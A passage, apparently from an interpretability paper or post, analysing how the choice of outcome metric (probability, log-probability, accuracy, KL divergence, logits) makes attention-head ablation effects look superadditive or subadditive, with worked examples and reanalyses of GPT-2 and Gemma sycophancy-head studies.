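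Suppose the heads' contributions to the logit difference add and both ablations hurt. The damage in probability is then superadditive when M = L − (a + b)/2 is positive, subadditive when it is negative, and exactly additive when it is zero. Here L is the intact margin, a and b are the drops in margin from ablating each head, and M is the margin halfway between the intact run and the run with both heads ablated. The switch occurs near an intact probability of 0.5 only when the effects are small. When a + b = 5, it occurs at an intact margin of 2.5, where p is 0.924.

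To see why, note that the four margins lie symmetrically around M. The intact and doubly ablated runs are at M ± (a + b)/2, and the two singly ablated runs are closer in, at M ± (a − b)/2. For the logistic curve, the probability at M + x plus the probability at M − x equals

1 + sinh(M) / [cosh(M) + cosh(x)].

When M is positive, this sum shrinks as x grows, so it is larger for the singly ablated pair. The interaction is that pair's sum minus the other pair's, so it is positive. When M is negative, the sum grows with x and the interaction is negative. A high intact probability therefore does not guarantee a superadditive scale term. If the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and each head contributes 2.5 to the logit difference, the joint damage is only 0.89 of the sum of the individual damages.

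At the other extreme, when a model is nearly certain, the joint damage from two ablations can be many times the sum of the separate damages. Vaintrob, in *Logits, log-odds, and loss for parallel circuits*, describes networks that combine independent sources of evidence by adding their logits, which is the same as multiplying their odds. Suppose a model has three such circuits, each giving odds of 100 to 1 for the right answer on its own. Together they give odds of a million to one. Removing one circuit raises the chance of error from about one in a million to one in 10,000, and removing two raises it to about one in 100. The joint damage in probability is about 50 times the sum of the separate damages, even though the circuits are independent. Vaintrob warns that this picture of parallel circuits isn't a theorem and fails when a model's computation gets at all complicated, but it gives one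 reason to expect contributions to add in logits more often than in probability.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls the part of an interaction that comes from the logistic curve "mechanical" and the part that comes from the variables influencing each other "conceptual". His example is a person deciding whether to buy a house. How much they like it and how good an investment it is each add to the logit, with no interaction. Liking the house more raises the probability of buying it by 15 percentage points if it is a terrible investment and by 23 points if it is a poor one, a mechanical interaction of +8 points. Among good investments, the same comparison gives −8 points. When Simonsohn adds a positive conceptual interaction to the logit, the interaction in probability among good investments is still about −8 points.

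Like Rohrer and Arslan, Simonsohn thinks the right scale depends on the question. He would count the mechanical part of an interaction when the outcome itself matters and exclude it when the outcome is only a proxy. In most ablation experiments, the outcome is a proxy.

Grossmann objects that the literature on interactions in logit models assumes that probability is the quantity of interest, which is the point in dispute. This criticism is fair to Norton and colleagues, who define the correct interaction as the one in probability, but less fair to Simonsohn, who prefers the logit coefficient for basic research.

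### Log-probability

Log-probability with two answers is −ln(1 + exp(−L)). Its slope is 1 − p and its curvature is −p(1 − p), so the scale term is

p(1 − p)ab.

This curve bends downwards everywhere, so if two ablations each lower the logit difference and their effects on it add, the damage in log-probability is superadditive, whatever the margin or the size of the effects. The last column of the table never falls below 1.

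The excess is small when the model performs badly and large when it performs well. At very low probabilities, ln p is almost equal to L, so it is nearly linear in L. Near a probability of 1, log-probability can hardly rise any further, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls saturation, and single ablations barely change it. Switching from probability to log-probability therefore avoids the curvature on prompts where the model performs badly, but may increase the ratio on prompts where it performs well.

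The scale term changes sign if one ablation helps, because the product ab is then negative. Removing one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers can have this effect. Suppose the intact margin is 1, removing head A lowers it by 2, and removing head B raises it by 1, with no interaction. The log-probability is −0.313 intact, −1.313 without A, −0.127 without B and −0.693 without both. The separate damages are 1.000 and −0.186, which sum to 0.814, but the joint damage is only 0.380. So a pair that is additive in the margin is subadditive in log-probability. The sign also reverses in probability. If the effects are small, pairing a helpful ablation with a harmful one gives a negative scale term at probabilities above 0.5 and a positive one below.

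A helpful ablation also brings the sum of the separate damages closer to zero, which makes ratios hard to compare. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the largest ratio of interaction to summed damage is +0.678, from an interaction of 0.122 and a summed damage of 0.180. The largest interaction in magnitude in the same experiment, −1.806, has a ratio of −0.237 because the summed damage for that model is 7.628. The paper therefore bases its conclusion on the undivided interaction.

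### When the conversion cancels an interaction

The effects so far have been additive in logits but not on the other scales, but the reverse also happens. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.95 with both heads intact, 0.80 with either one removed and 0.65 with both removed. Removing either head lowers the probability by 0.15 and removing both lowers it by 0.30, so the effects are exactly additive in probability.

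| Outcome | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | D(A) + D(B) | D(AB) | Joint ÷ summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Logit difference | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 3.12 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability | −0.051 | −0.223 | −0.431 | 0.344 | 0.379 | 1.10 |

The logits are subadditive, with an interaction of −0.79. The positive scale term cancels this interaction in probability and reverses its sign in log-probability. If the heads add their contributions to the logits, something in the model made the second removal less harmful than the first, and a researcher who looked only at probabilities would miss this effect.

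Strong backup behaviour can disappear in the same way when effects are measured in probability. Let the intact model's logit difference be 0, and let removing either head lower it by 1. If the heads were independent, removing both would lower it by 2. Suppose instead it falls by 3.23, because each head partly compensates for the loss of the other. The four probabilities are then 0.500, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.038. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by 0.231 and removing both lowers it by 0.462, so the effects look additive.

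Additive damage in probability therefore doesn't establish that components are independent, just as superadditive damage doesn't establish that one backs up another. Gong and colleagues found superadditive damage when they removed GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups together. They measured it in the logit difference, so the result doesn't depend on the conversion to probability. Removing a random set of the same number of heads caused approximately additive damage.

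### The rest of the vocabulary

In a real language model, the probability of "Mary" depends on the logits of all other tokens as well as that of "John". If a head adds 1 to the logits of both names, removing it leaves the logit difference unchanged but can greatly reduce the probability of "Mary".

Intact GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives "Mary" an average probability of 49%. If a single prompt had both of these values, "John" would have a probability of about 1.4%, and all other tokens together would have nearly 50%. Suppose that two heads each add 1 to the logit of "Mary" and affect nothing else.

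| Outcome | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | Joint ÷ summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Probability among all tokens | 0.490 | 0.261 | 0.115 | 0.82 |
| Probability among the two names | 0.972 | 0.928 | 0.826 | 1.66 |

Two papers could both report "probability" for these runs and reach opposite conclusions, because the model is near the top of the curve if probability is normalized over only the names and in the middle if it is normalized over every token.

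One could repair the curvature rule by replacing L with the log-odds of "Mary" against the rest of the vocabulary, ln[P/(1 − P)], because the probability is always the logistic function of the log-odds. But contributions that add in every logit need not add in the log-odds, because the log-odds depend on the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. If both heads suppress the same wrong tokens, the drop in the log-odds from ablating them tends to be superadditive, and if they suppress different ones it tends to be subadditive.

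The rule that log-probability is superadditive whenever both ablations hurt can also fail when there are more than two possible tokens. Suppose the only tokens are "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits 2, 0 and 0. Head A suppresses "John", so removing A raises that logit to 2. Head B does the same for "the". Neither head affects the other's token, and their effects on the logits add exactly. The probability of "Mary" falls from 0.787 to 0.468 when either head is removed and to 0.333 when both are. In log-probability, each removal alone does 0.519 of damage, and removing both does 0.859, which is 0.83 of the sum. The joint damage is smaller than the sum because, after "Mary" loses probability to "John", it has less to lose to "the". For small effects, the interaction in log-probability is the covariance between the two heads' effects on the logits, with each token weighted by its probability.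 With two answers and two harmful ablations, this covariance is always positive, but with a full vocabulary it can have either sign.

Research on how models improve with size shows the same dependence on wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how accuracy on multiple-choice questions is computed. They started with the log-probability of the correct choice among all tokens, converted it to a probability, restricted that to the available choices, and then recorded whether the correct choice had the highest probability. At each step they measured how closely the score on each question tracked the computing power used in training.

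In a study of training, the correlation on a benchmark of science questions was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the outcome was log-probability. Converting to probability preserves order, so it did not affect rank correlations. Restricting the probability to the available choices cut the share of questions to about 40%, because it brings in the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which fluctuate for other reasons. Converting to accuracy lowered the share further. Although the study did not involve ablation, the same steps separate the five outcome metrics. Only the conversion between probability and log-probability can be described by an increasing function. With more than two tokens, moving from either of them to the logit difference changes what is being compared.

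The logit difference can still be a good choice for the indirect object task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends it partly because it isn't affected by heads that only make names in general more likely. But when the logit difference and the probability of "Mary" give different results for an interaction, curvature may explain only part of the gap, because the heads may also interact through tokens that the logit difference leaves out.

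### Accuracy as a threshold

On a single prompt, accuracy is a step function of the right answer's margin over its strongest rival. A step has no useful slope or curvature, so the approximate rule doesn't apply to it. The exact subtraction still does, and it can give any of three answers for the same pair of heads. Take the two heads that contribute 2.5 each:

| Intact margin | Correct when intact | Correct with one head removed | Correct with both removed | I(A,B) in accuracy |
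|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | −1 |
| −1 | No | No | No | 0 |

At a margin of 6, the model is so far above the threshold that losing both heads doesn't change its accuracy (a ceiling effect). At −1, it is already wrong, so its accuracy can't fall further (a floor effect). In both cases the interaction is zero because all three damages are zero, so it can't be used to tell whether the heads work together. Loftus excluded such data from his argument about interactions. He assumed that no probability in the experiment is exactly 0 or 1, because at those limits the outcome stops responding to the underlying variable.

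Averaged over many prompts, accuracy becomes a smoother curve, but its shape depends on how difficult the prompts are. Suppose that on every prompt A contributes a and B contributes b, with a no larger than b. Removing A turns a right answer into a wrong one if the intact margin is between 0 and a. Removing B does so if the margin is between 0 and b, and removing both does so if it is between 0 and a + b. The interaction in accuracy is therefore

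(share of prompts with margins between b and a + b) − (share with margins between 0 and a).

Suppose each head contributes 1 to the margin, 10% of prompts have margins between 0 and 1, and 30% have margins between 1 and 2. Removing either head lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 40, twice the sum of the individual effects. If the two percentages are swapped, removing either head lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing both still lowers it by 40, two-thirds of the sum. The heads contribute the same amount in both cases, so the interaction in accuracy differs only because the prompts' margins are distributed differently.

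This complicates comparisons between models. The 85.5% of flipped examples that no single ablation could flip in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* came from Qwen-VL 7B. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* concludes that the rate of redundancy depends on the architecture. However, the two percentages could differ even if no head in either model compensated for any other, because a head that makes a large contribution can often push an example over the threshold alone, while it usually takes several heads when 21 of them make small contributions.

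A threshold can also exaggerate the importance of a single head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that one of many contributing heads may appear solely responsible because its contribution happened to move the output past the threshold.

### GPT-2 at the floor and near the ceiling

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared accuracy and log-probability on arithmetic, which GPT-2 small can't do, and copying, which it does almost perfectly. The arithmetic prompts were sums such as "Q: 7+12=", with both numbers between 1 and 20. Each copying prompt contained four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Each task had 200 examples. An answer counted as correct only if each of its tokens was the model's top choice, given the correct tokens before it.

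| | Arithmetic | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact model | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Mean log-probability of the correct answer | −7.44 | −0.83 |

Huang ablated each of the model's 144 heads in turn by setting its output to zero. Huang used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most, then tested them on the other half. There, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads chosen at random and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (correlation 0.974), so these differences were not noise.

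Accuracy on arithmetic was already zero before Huang removed any heads, so removing one could not lower it. Measured by accuracy, every head's effect and every interaction between two heads would have been exactly zero. But the same five heads did affect the log-probability of the correct sum. Huang reports that their average effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on arithmetic, which implies that removing one of them lowered that log-probability by about 0.27.

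Huang makes a weaker claim about the ceiling, where a large enough loss would still lower accuracy. But log-probability can fall considerably before that happens. A mean log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 44% for the correct word. Lowering the mean by 0.412 reduces that probability to about 29%, which may still be higher than any other word's. If removing two such heads together did push other words ahead, accuracy would fall little when either head was removed alone but a lot when both were.

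The results support using log-probability to detect the effect of a single head, which was Huang's purpose. The study didn't remove heads in pairs. Log-probability is a graded outcome that avoids the floor, but it is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, so effects that add in log-odds generally don't add in log-probability. Suppose that removing either of two heads lowered the log-probability from −0.83 by 0.412, and that their effects on the log-odds added exactly. Removing both would lower the log-probability by about 0.91, or 10% more than the sum of the separate effects.

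The ceiling also depends on the model. When Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, accuracy was again 0.0% on arithmetic but 90.0% on copying, which leaves more examples close enough to the threshold for a single ablation to flip. Because Huang used zero ablation, some of the measured effects may be general disruption. In GPT-2 small, a larger rerun found a difference of only 0.056, well within the range for random heads, so it remains unclear whether the five heads matter more to copying than to arithmetic.

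### Averaging over prompts

When researchers average over prompts, the result can depend on whether they average before or after converting the logits. Suppose an easy prompt has a margin of 7, a hard prompt has a margin of −1, and each head contributes 2 to both margins.

| | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, easy prompt | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Margin, hard prompt | −1 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
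| Probability, easy prompt | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.953 | +0.035 |
| Probability, hard prompt | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.007 | −0.181 |
| Mean of the two probabilities | 0.634 | 0.520 | 0.480 | −0.073 |
| Probability at the mean margin | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 | +0.241 |

The margins are additive on both prompts and on average. Averaging the probabilities nevertheless gives a subadditive result, while averaging the margins first and then converting the averages to probabilities gives a superadditive one.

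The sign of the mean interaction also depends on the mix of easy and hard prompts. If hard prompts made up less than about 16% of the set, the small positive interactions on the easy prompts would outweigh the large negative ones on the hard prompts, and the mean probability would be superadditive. So two groups who ablate the same heads in the same model could disagree on the sign because one of them wrote harder prompts.

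Converting an average can even create an interaction where no prompt has one on any scale. Suppose that only head A matters on one prompt and only head B matters on another. On each prompt, the intact margin is 3, removing the head that matters lowers it to −1, and removing the other head changes nothing, so the effects are additive in every outcome. The mean probability is also additive, at 0.953 intact, 0.611 with either head removed and 0.269 with both removed. But after taking the logarithm of these means, the joint damage is 1.42 times the sum of the two individual damages, and after converting the means to log-odds, it is 0.78 times the sum. Taking logarithms for each prompt before averaging avoids this.

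The order of averaging has affected a well-known result, the finding that the indirect object circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts for the circuit and for the full model, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was substantially higher. The percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands, presumably because the full model's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts.

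The average ratio of joint to summed damage has the same weakness. Miller and colleagues also found that the score depended on the order of the two names in the sentence. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. An average interaction may likewise describe few of the prompts it was computed from.

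## KL divergence: interactions between heads whose logit effects simply add

Unlike the other four outcomes, KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's output has moved from the intact one, whichever answer is right.

That can be an advantage. A circuit that omits GPT-2 small's negative name movers can appear to match or exceed the full model's performance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls this an unsolved problem and mentions KL divergence as a proposed remedy, although KL divergence also tracks a lot of variation that researchers may not care about. Another drawback arises when researchers remove heads in pairs, because two heads whose effects on the logits add exactly will usually interact in KL divergence.

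### A distance has no direction

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, with a logit margin of 1 between them when intact. Removing head A lowers the margin by 1, removing head B raises it by 1, and removing both leaves it at 1. The effects on the margin add exactly, but the KL divergence from the intact model is 0.111 without A, 0.083 without B and zero without both, so the interaction is −0.194.

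On the KL scale this is a crossover interaction. Removing B moves the output away from the intact output when A is present and back toward it when A is gone, so no increasing transformation of the KL divergence can make the effects additive. This is compatible with the earlier proof about crossovers because KL divergence is not an increasing function of the margin. It falls as the margin rises to its intact value, then increases as the margin rises further.

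With a full vocabulary, KL divergence also depends on the probabilities of tokens that the margin leaves out, so the margin alone doesn't determine it.

### The approximation for small changes

Let p(v) be the intact probability of token v, and let δ(v) be the change in its logit when a head is removed. The ablated probability is p(v)·exp(δ(v)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula:

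KL = ln Σᵥ p(v)·exp(δ(v)) − Σᵥ p(v)·δ(v).

*Logit-Coordinate Generative Models for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Tabular Data* (2026) starts from an equivalent identity to derive the approximation for small changes. Write m for the average change, Σ p(v)δ(v). For small δ, exp(δ) is about 1 + δ + ½δ², so the logarithm is about m + ½Σ p(v)δ(v)² − ½m². Subtracting m leaves

KL ≈ ½[Σᵥ p(v)δ(v)² − m²].

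The bracket is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its intact probability. In matrix form,

KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The matrix F has p(v)[1 − p(v)] on its diagonal and −p(u)p(v) everywhere else. There is no term proportional to δ because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

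To second order, logit changes of δ and −δ give the same divergence, so a small improvement counts as much as an equal loss. Adding a constant to every logit gives zero divergence. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence makes no difference at this order, although it can matter a great deal for large changes.

### Where the interaction comes from

If removing A changes the logits by δ₁, removing B changes them by δ₂, and the effects add exactly, then removing both changes them by δ₁ + δ₂. The joint divergence is approximately

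½(δ₁ + δ₂)ᵀF(δ₁ + δ₂) = ½δ₁ᵀFδ₁ + ½δ₂ᵀFδ₂ + δ₁ᵀFδ₂.

The first two terms are the separate divergences, K₁ and K₂, so the interaction is δ₁ᵀFδ₂, the probability-weighted covariance between the two heads' effects on the logits. It is positive if the heads push the output in the same direction and negative if they push it in opposite directions. Researchers who call superadditive damage "synergy" and subadditive damage "redundancy" would find synergy in the first case and redundancy in the second, even though neither head affects what the other does.

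The same covariance appeared as the small-effect interaction in log-probability. When logit changes add exactly, the KL and log-probability interactions are equal for changes of any size. The damage in log-probability is ln Σ p(v)exp(δ(v)) − δ(r), where r is the right answer. This differs from the KL divergence only by a term linear in δ, which cancels when the separate damages are subtracted from the joint damage. The two invented heads in the first section therefore had an interaction of +0.929 on both scales. Their ratio of joint to summed damage differed between the scales because their separate damages differed.

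A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to produce the whole range of results. Let the intact probabilities be 0.5 for "Mary", 0.25 for "John" and 0.25 for "the". Then

| F | Mary | John | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| John | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| the | −0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.1875 |

Removing A lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.2 and changes nothing else, so K₁ is ½ × 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.005. The next table pairs A with five versions of B. In every row the logit changes add exactly.

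| Effect of removing B | K₂ | δ₁ᵀFδ₂ | Joint KL | Joint ÷ summed | Ratio without the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers "Mary" by 0.2 | 0.00500 | +0.01000 | 0.02000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Raises "John" by 0.2 | 0.00375 | +0.00500 | 0.01375 | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Raises "John" by 0.2, lowers "the" by 0.2 | 0.01000 | 0 | 0.01500 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Lowers "John" by 0.2 | 0.00375 | −0.00500 | 0.00375 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
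| Raises "Mary" by 0.2 | 0.00500 | −0.01000 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, A supports "Mary" and B suppresses "John". These are two separate contributions to the same task, but a researcher with only the KL values would see joint damage 1.6 times as large as the sum of the individual damages. In the fourth row, B supports "John" instead, and the joint damage is less than half the sum.

### How far the ratio can move

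A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Here the standard deviations are √(2K₁) and √(2K₂), so the interaction lies between −2√(K₁K₂) and +2√(K₁K₂). Dividing the joint divergence by K₁ + K₂ gives the range of ratios that additive logits allow:

1 ± 2√(K₁K₂)/(K₁ + K₂).

Since 2√(K₁K₂) is never larger than K₁ + K₂, the ratio for a pair lies between 0 and 2. It can equal 0 or 2 only if ablating each head alone gives the same divergence. The range narrows as the two divergences become less equal. It is 0.2 to 1.8 when one is four times the other, and about 0.8 to 1.2 when one is a hundred times the other. An unequal pair therefore gives a stricter test of whether the logit changes add.

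The same range applies to divergences averaged over prompts if all the averages use the same prompts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of √(k₁k₂) over prompts cannot exceed √(K₁K₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the divergences on one prompt and K₁ and K₂ are their averages.

For a group of n heads there is a cross term for every pair, and the ratio can lie anywhere from 0 to n.

These limits depend on the approximation, which uses F at the intact output. This can be badly wrong, as it is for the two heads in the first section, which each contributed 2.5 to a margin of 4. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.055 for removing one head and 0.221 for removing both, so the joint divergence is twice the sum of the separate ones. The true divergences are 0.138 and 1.205, which make the joint divergence 4.36 times the sum. The approximation is too low because the intact model was nearly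 certain, so F was tiny at its output and grew as the margin fell.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the approximation in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. They nudged the residual stream in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and predicted each divergence from F and the model's local sensitivity to the nudge. The predictions closely tracked the observed divergences. Removing a head is a different intervention from a random nudge, so this is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the approximation works for ablation.

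Shafran and Geva also found that the output is sensitive to few directions in the residual stream. They calculated an effective number of directions, giving less weight to those that affect the output weakly. The median was about 25 for Gemma-2-9B, out of several thousand dimensions. Two random directions in a space with about 25 effective dimensions typically have a correlation of around 1/√25, or 0.2, positive or negative. If two unrelated nudges had equal separate divergences, the ratio on a single prompt would therefore typically be about 0.2 above or below 1. Heads that researchers select because they matter to the same behaviour could easily be more closely aligned than that.

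### Sycophancy heads in Gemma

*Gotta Catch them all* labels pairs of heads "synergistic" or "redundant" based on KL divergence. It studies sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, using 948 short situations in which someone is under social pressure to agree. Another language model wrote the situations. For example, a manager might present misleading quarterly results and ask for a sign-off. Each situation appears with four system prompts. Three describe sycophantic characters, who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and the fourth describes a balanced and honest person.

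The study removed heads one at a time from six layers by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from that of the intact model. For 26 of the 96 heads, removal did at least 1.5 times as much damage under the warmth prompt as under the other two sycophantic prompts. No head was similarly selective for approval or conflict avoidance. The study then removed six pairs of heads under the warmth prompt, apparently by the same method.

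The paper interprets the three ratios above 1 as evidence of complementary computations and the three below 1 as evidence that heads compensate for each other. All six ratios lie between 0 and 2, so based on these figures alone, heads with exactly additive effects on the logits could have produced them.

The last two columns below apply the tighter bound. They are calculated from the published figures and do not come from the study. The correlation is the one the two heads' logit changes would need to have if those changes added exactly.

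| Heads | Joint KL | Summed KL | Ratio | Study's label | Range with additive logits | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.740 | Synergistic | 0.00 to 2.00 | 0.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.507 | Synergistic | 0.19 to 1.81 | 0.62 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.426 | Synergistic | 0.16 to 1.84 | 0.51 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 | Strongly redundant | 0.07 to 1.93 | −0.83 |
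| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.277 | Strongly redundant | 0.02 to 1.98 | −0.74 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.161 | Strongly redundant | 0.01 to 1.99 | −0.85 |

The study gives separate divergences for both heads in only two of these pairs: 0.008 and 0.007 for heads 22.9 and 22.3, and 0.005 and 0.011 for heads 22.10 and 22.11. For the other pairs, the separate values can be calculated from the sums. The first three sums involve only three heads, and solving them gives about 0.0095 for 22.9, 0.0085 for 22.3 and 0.0025 for 26.6. Either of the last two sums then gives about 0.0065 for 18.5. Rounding makes these values uncertain, but not enough to move any ratio outside its range.

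The published separate values for 22.9 and 22.3 add up to 0.015, but the table of pairs lists their sum as 0.018. For 22.10 and 22.11, the corresponding figures are 0.016 and 0.019. The separate and joint measurements may have used different prompts. The discrepancy matters most for the first pair, because dividing the joint value of 0.032 by 0.015 would give 2.13, above the limit of 2, although rounding alone could bring the ratio down to 1.97. The calculation above therefore takes each ratio from the table of pairs and uses the separate values only for the relative sizes of the two heads.

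If the logit changes add, heads 22.9 and 22.3 push the output in similar directions, and 18.5 pushes against both. The correlations for the three pairs also have to be compatible, since not every set of three is possible. Here 0.74, −0.74 and −0.85 are compatible, so a single additive account, with no compensation between heads, can fit all the results for these three heads.

The check assumes that the logit changes are small on each prompt and that the sums and joint values in the table of pairs come from the same prompts. The first assumption looks reasonable on average, since even the largest joint divergence, 0.032, corresponds to logit changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.25. But a few prompts could have much larger changes, and the approximation could fail on those.

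The study's labels may still be right, because heads that do interact in the logits could have produced the same six ratios. The additive account also requires correlations between 0.5 and 0.85 in size, well above the 0.2 or so expected from random directions, so the heads would have to be systematically aligned or opposed. That is plausible for heads like 26.6, 22.9 and 22.3, which the study found to be the three most selective for the warmth prompt, but nobody has shown it.

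Two details of the experiment make it harder to accept the study's description of heads 22.10 and 22.11 as mutually substitutable backups. First, the heads are in the same layer, so neither can adjust its own output when the other is removed. Any compensation would have to happen afterwards, in normalisation or in later layers. Second, setting the heads to zero did 10.8 and 6.65 times as much damage, respectively, as replacing them with their average outputs, so much of the measured damage may come from losing a roughly constant contribution. If the two heads' constant contributions push the logits in opposite directions, removing both will do little damage whether or not either head can replace the other.

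The study also removed heads in groups. When it removed its six highest-priority heads together, the divergence under the warmth prompt was 0.0057, while the heads' individual divergences summed to 0.0322. The ratio of joint to summed divergence was 0.176 for warmth, 0.169 for approval and 0.239 for conflict avoidance. *Gotta Catch them all* concludes that the six heads compensate for each other almost entirely. If their logit effects simply add, a ratio this low would instead mean that those effects largely cancel.

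The ratios reported in the first section for the group of ten heads are all well within the range of 0 to 10 that is possible when logit effects add. The lowest, 0.963 for warmth, is only weak evidence that the heads work independently, because large positive and negative cross terms among the 45 pairs could cancel to leave a ratio near 1. Together the ten heads accounted for 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer, so even a correct account of how they interact would explain little of the behaviour.

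### Subtracting the logits before taking a size

The trouble arises because KL divergence reduces each ablation to a size before the subtraction. Sizes don't add even when the changes themselves do, just as walking three kilometres north and four kilometres east leaves a person five kilometres from the start. The remedy is to subtract the logit changes first:

i = δ(AB) − δ(A) − δ(B).

This is a vector with one entry per token. If the two heads' effects add, every entry is zero. A vector whose entries all equal the same constant also counts as zero. The researcher computes the vector's size only after subtracting, for example as ½iᵀFi, which is in the same units as the KL divergence. Gong and colleagues subtract logits in this way and use the same F to measure effects in conditional co-ablation, their method for finding backup heads.

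No extra ablation runs are needed, because the four runs that give the KL divergences already produce the logits. For small changes, the same vectors also split the interaction in KL into its sources:

I(A,B) ≈ δ(A)ᵀFδ(B) + [δ(A) + δ(B)]ᵀF i + ½iᵀFi.

The first term depends only on how the heads' separate effects align. The other two terms are zero when the logit changes add. Reporting the first term separately would have resolved most of the uncertainty about the sycophancy heads.

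The split can also reveal an interaction that doesn't show up in KL divergence. In the three-token example, suppose removing either head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 0.283 instead of 0.4. Each separate divergence is 0.005 and the joint divergence is 0.010, so the ratio is 1 and the heads look independent. The interaction vector has an entry of +0.117 for "Mary", because the second removal lowers the logit by less than half as much as the first. A KL ratio of 1 is therefore no better evidence that logit effects add than a ratio of 1.5 is evidence that they don't.

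The size of the interaction vector should be calculated for each prompt before averaging. If the right name is "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, the vectors could cancel in the average even if the heads interact strongly on both prompts. Because sizes are never negative, their average will be above zero for almost any pair of heads in a real model. Comparing it with the average for randomly chosen pairs would show whether it is unusually large.

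F weights tokens by their intact probabilities, so it gives little weight to a token that was very unlikely in the intact model, even if removing both heads makes that token the top choice. The exact KL divergence would capture such a change. For ablations that large, one could measure the KL divergence between the actual output distribution with both heads removed and the distribution predicted by adding δ(A) and δ(B) to the intact logits. This divergence is zero if the logit changes add, however large they are.

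A researcher also can't tell from the size of an interaction whether the joint damage is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate damages. To find out, they have to choose a direction in the logits. In the indirect object task, the interaction in the logit difference is the entry of i for "John" minus the entry for "Mary", and its sign shows whether the joint damage is larger or smaller.

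## Interactions in the logits themselves: normalisation, later layers and self-repair

Subtracting the logits before measuring the size of any effect removes the interactions that probability, accuracy and KL divergence create. Any interaction that remains comes from the network itself. Ablation effects fail to add in the logits in several known ways, although there is a good argument that they should add.

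### Why logits should add

Just before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number σ that is proportional to the stream's length. Everything else between the final stream and the logits is linear. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this out for a model with a simple form of normalisation. Let cⱼ be the output of component j at the last position, and let u be the direction in the stream that separates the right answer's logit from the wrong one's. Then

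margin = (1/σ) Σⱼ u·cⱼ.

The term u·cⱼ/σ is the direct effect of component j. If σ stays fixed and no other component changes its output, setting a head to zero subtracts that head's term from the margin, and setting two heads to zero subtracts both terms. The damage is then exactly additive, however large the terms are.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* uses this structure to argue that logits are the natural unit for transformers. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it is harder for it to multiply that difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the output needed depends on what all the other components contribute. For example, a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference on every indirect object prompt, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" varies with the rest of the model.

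The guide concludes, from experience rather than a measured frequency, that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". The exceptions it lists are normalisation, backup heads, and components whose output depends on the logit difference already in the stream. In the equation above, these exceptions break additivity by changing σ or some other cⱼ.

### When the divisor changes

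Suppose that the stream has a component s along the margin direction and a component of length 8 at right angles to it. Heads A and B each add 2 to s, and the rest of the model adds another 2. The model divides the stream by its length, √(s² + 64), and then multiplies by 10, so the margin is

10s / √(s² + 64).

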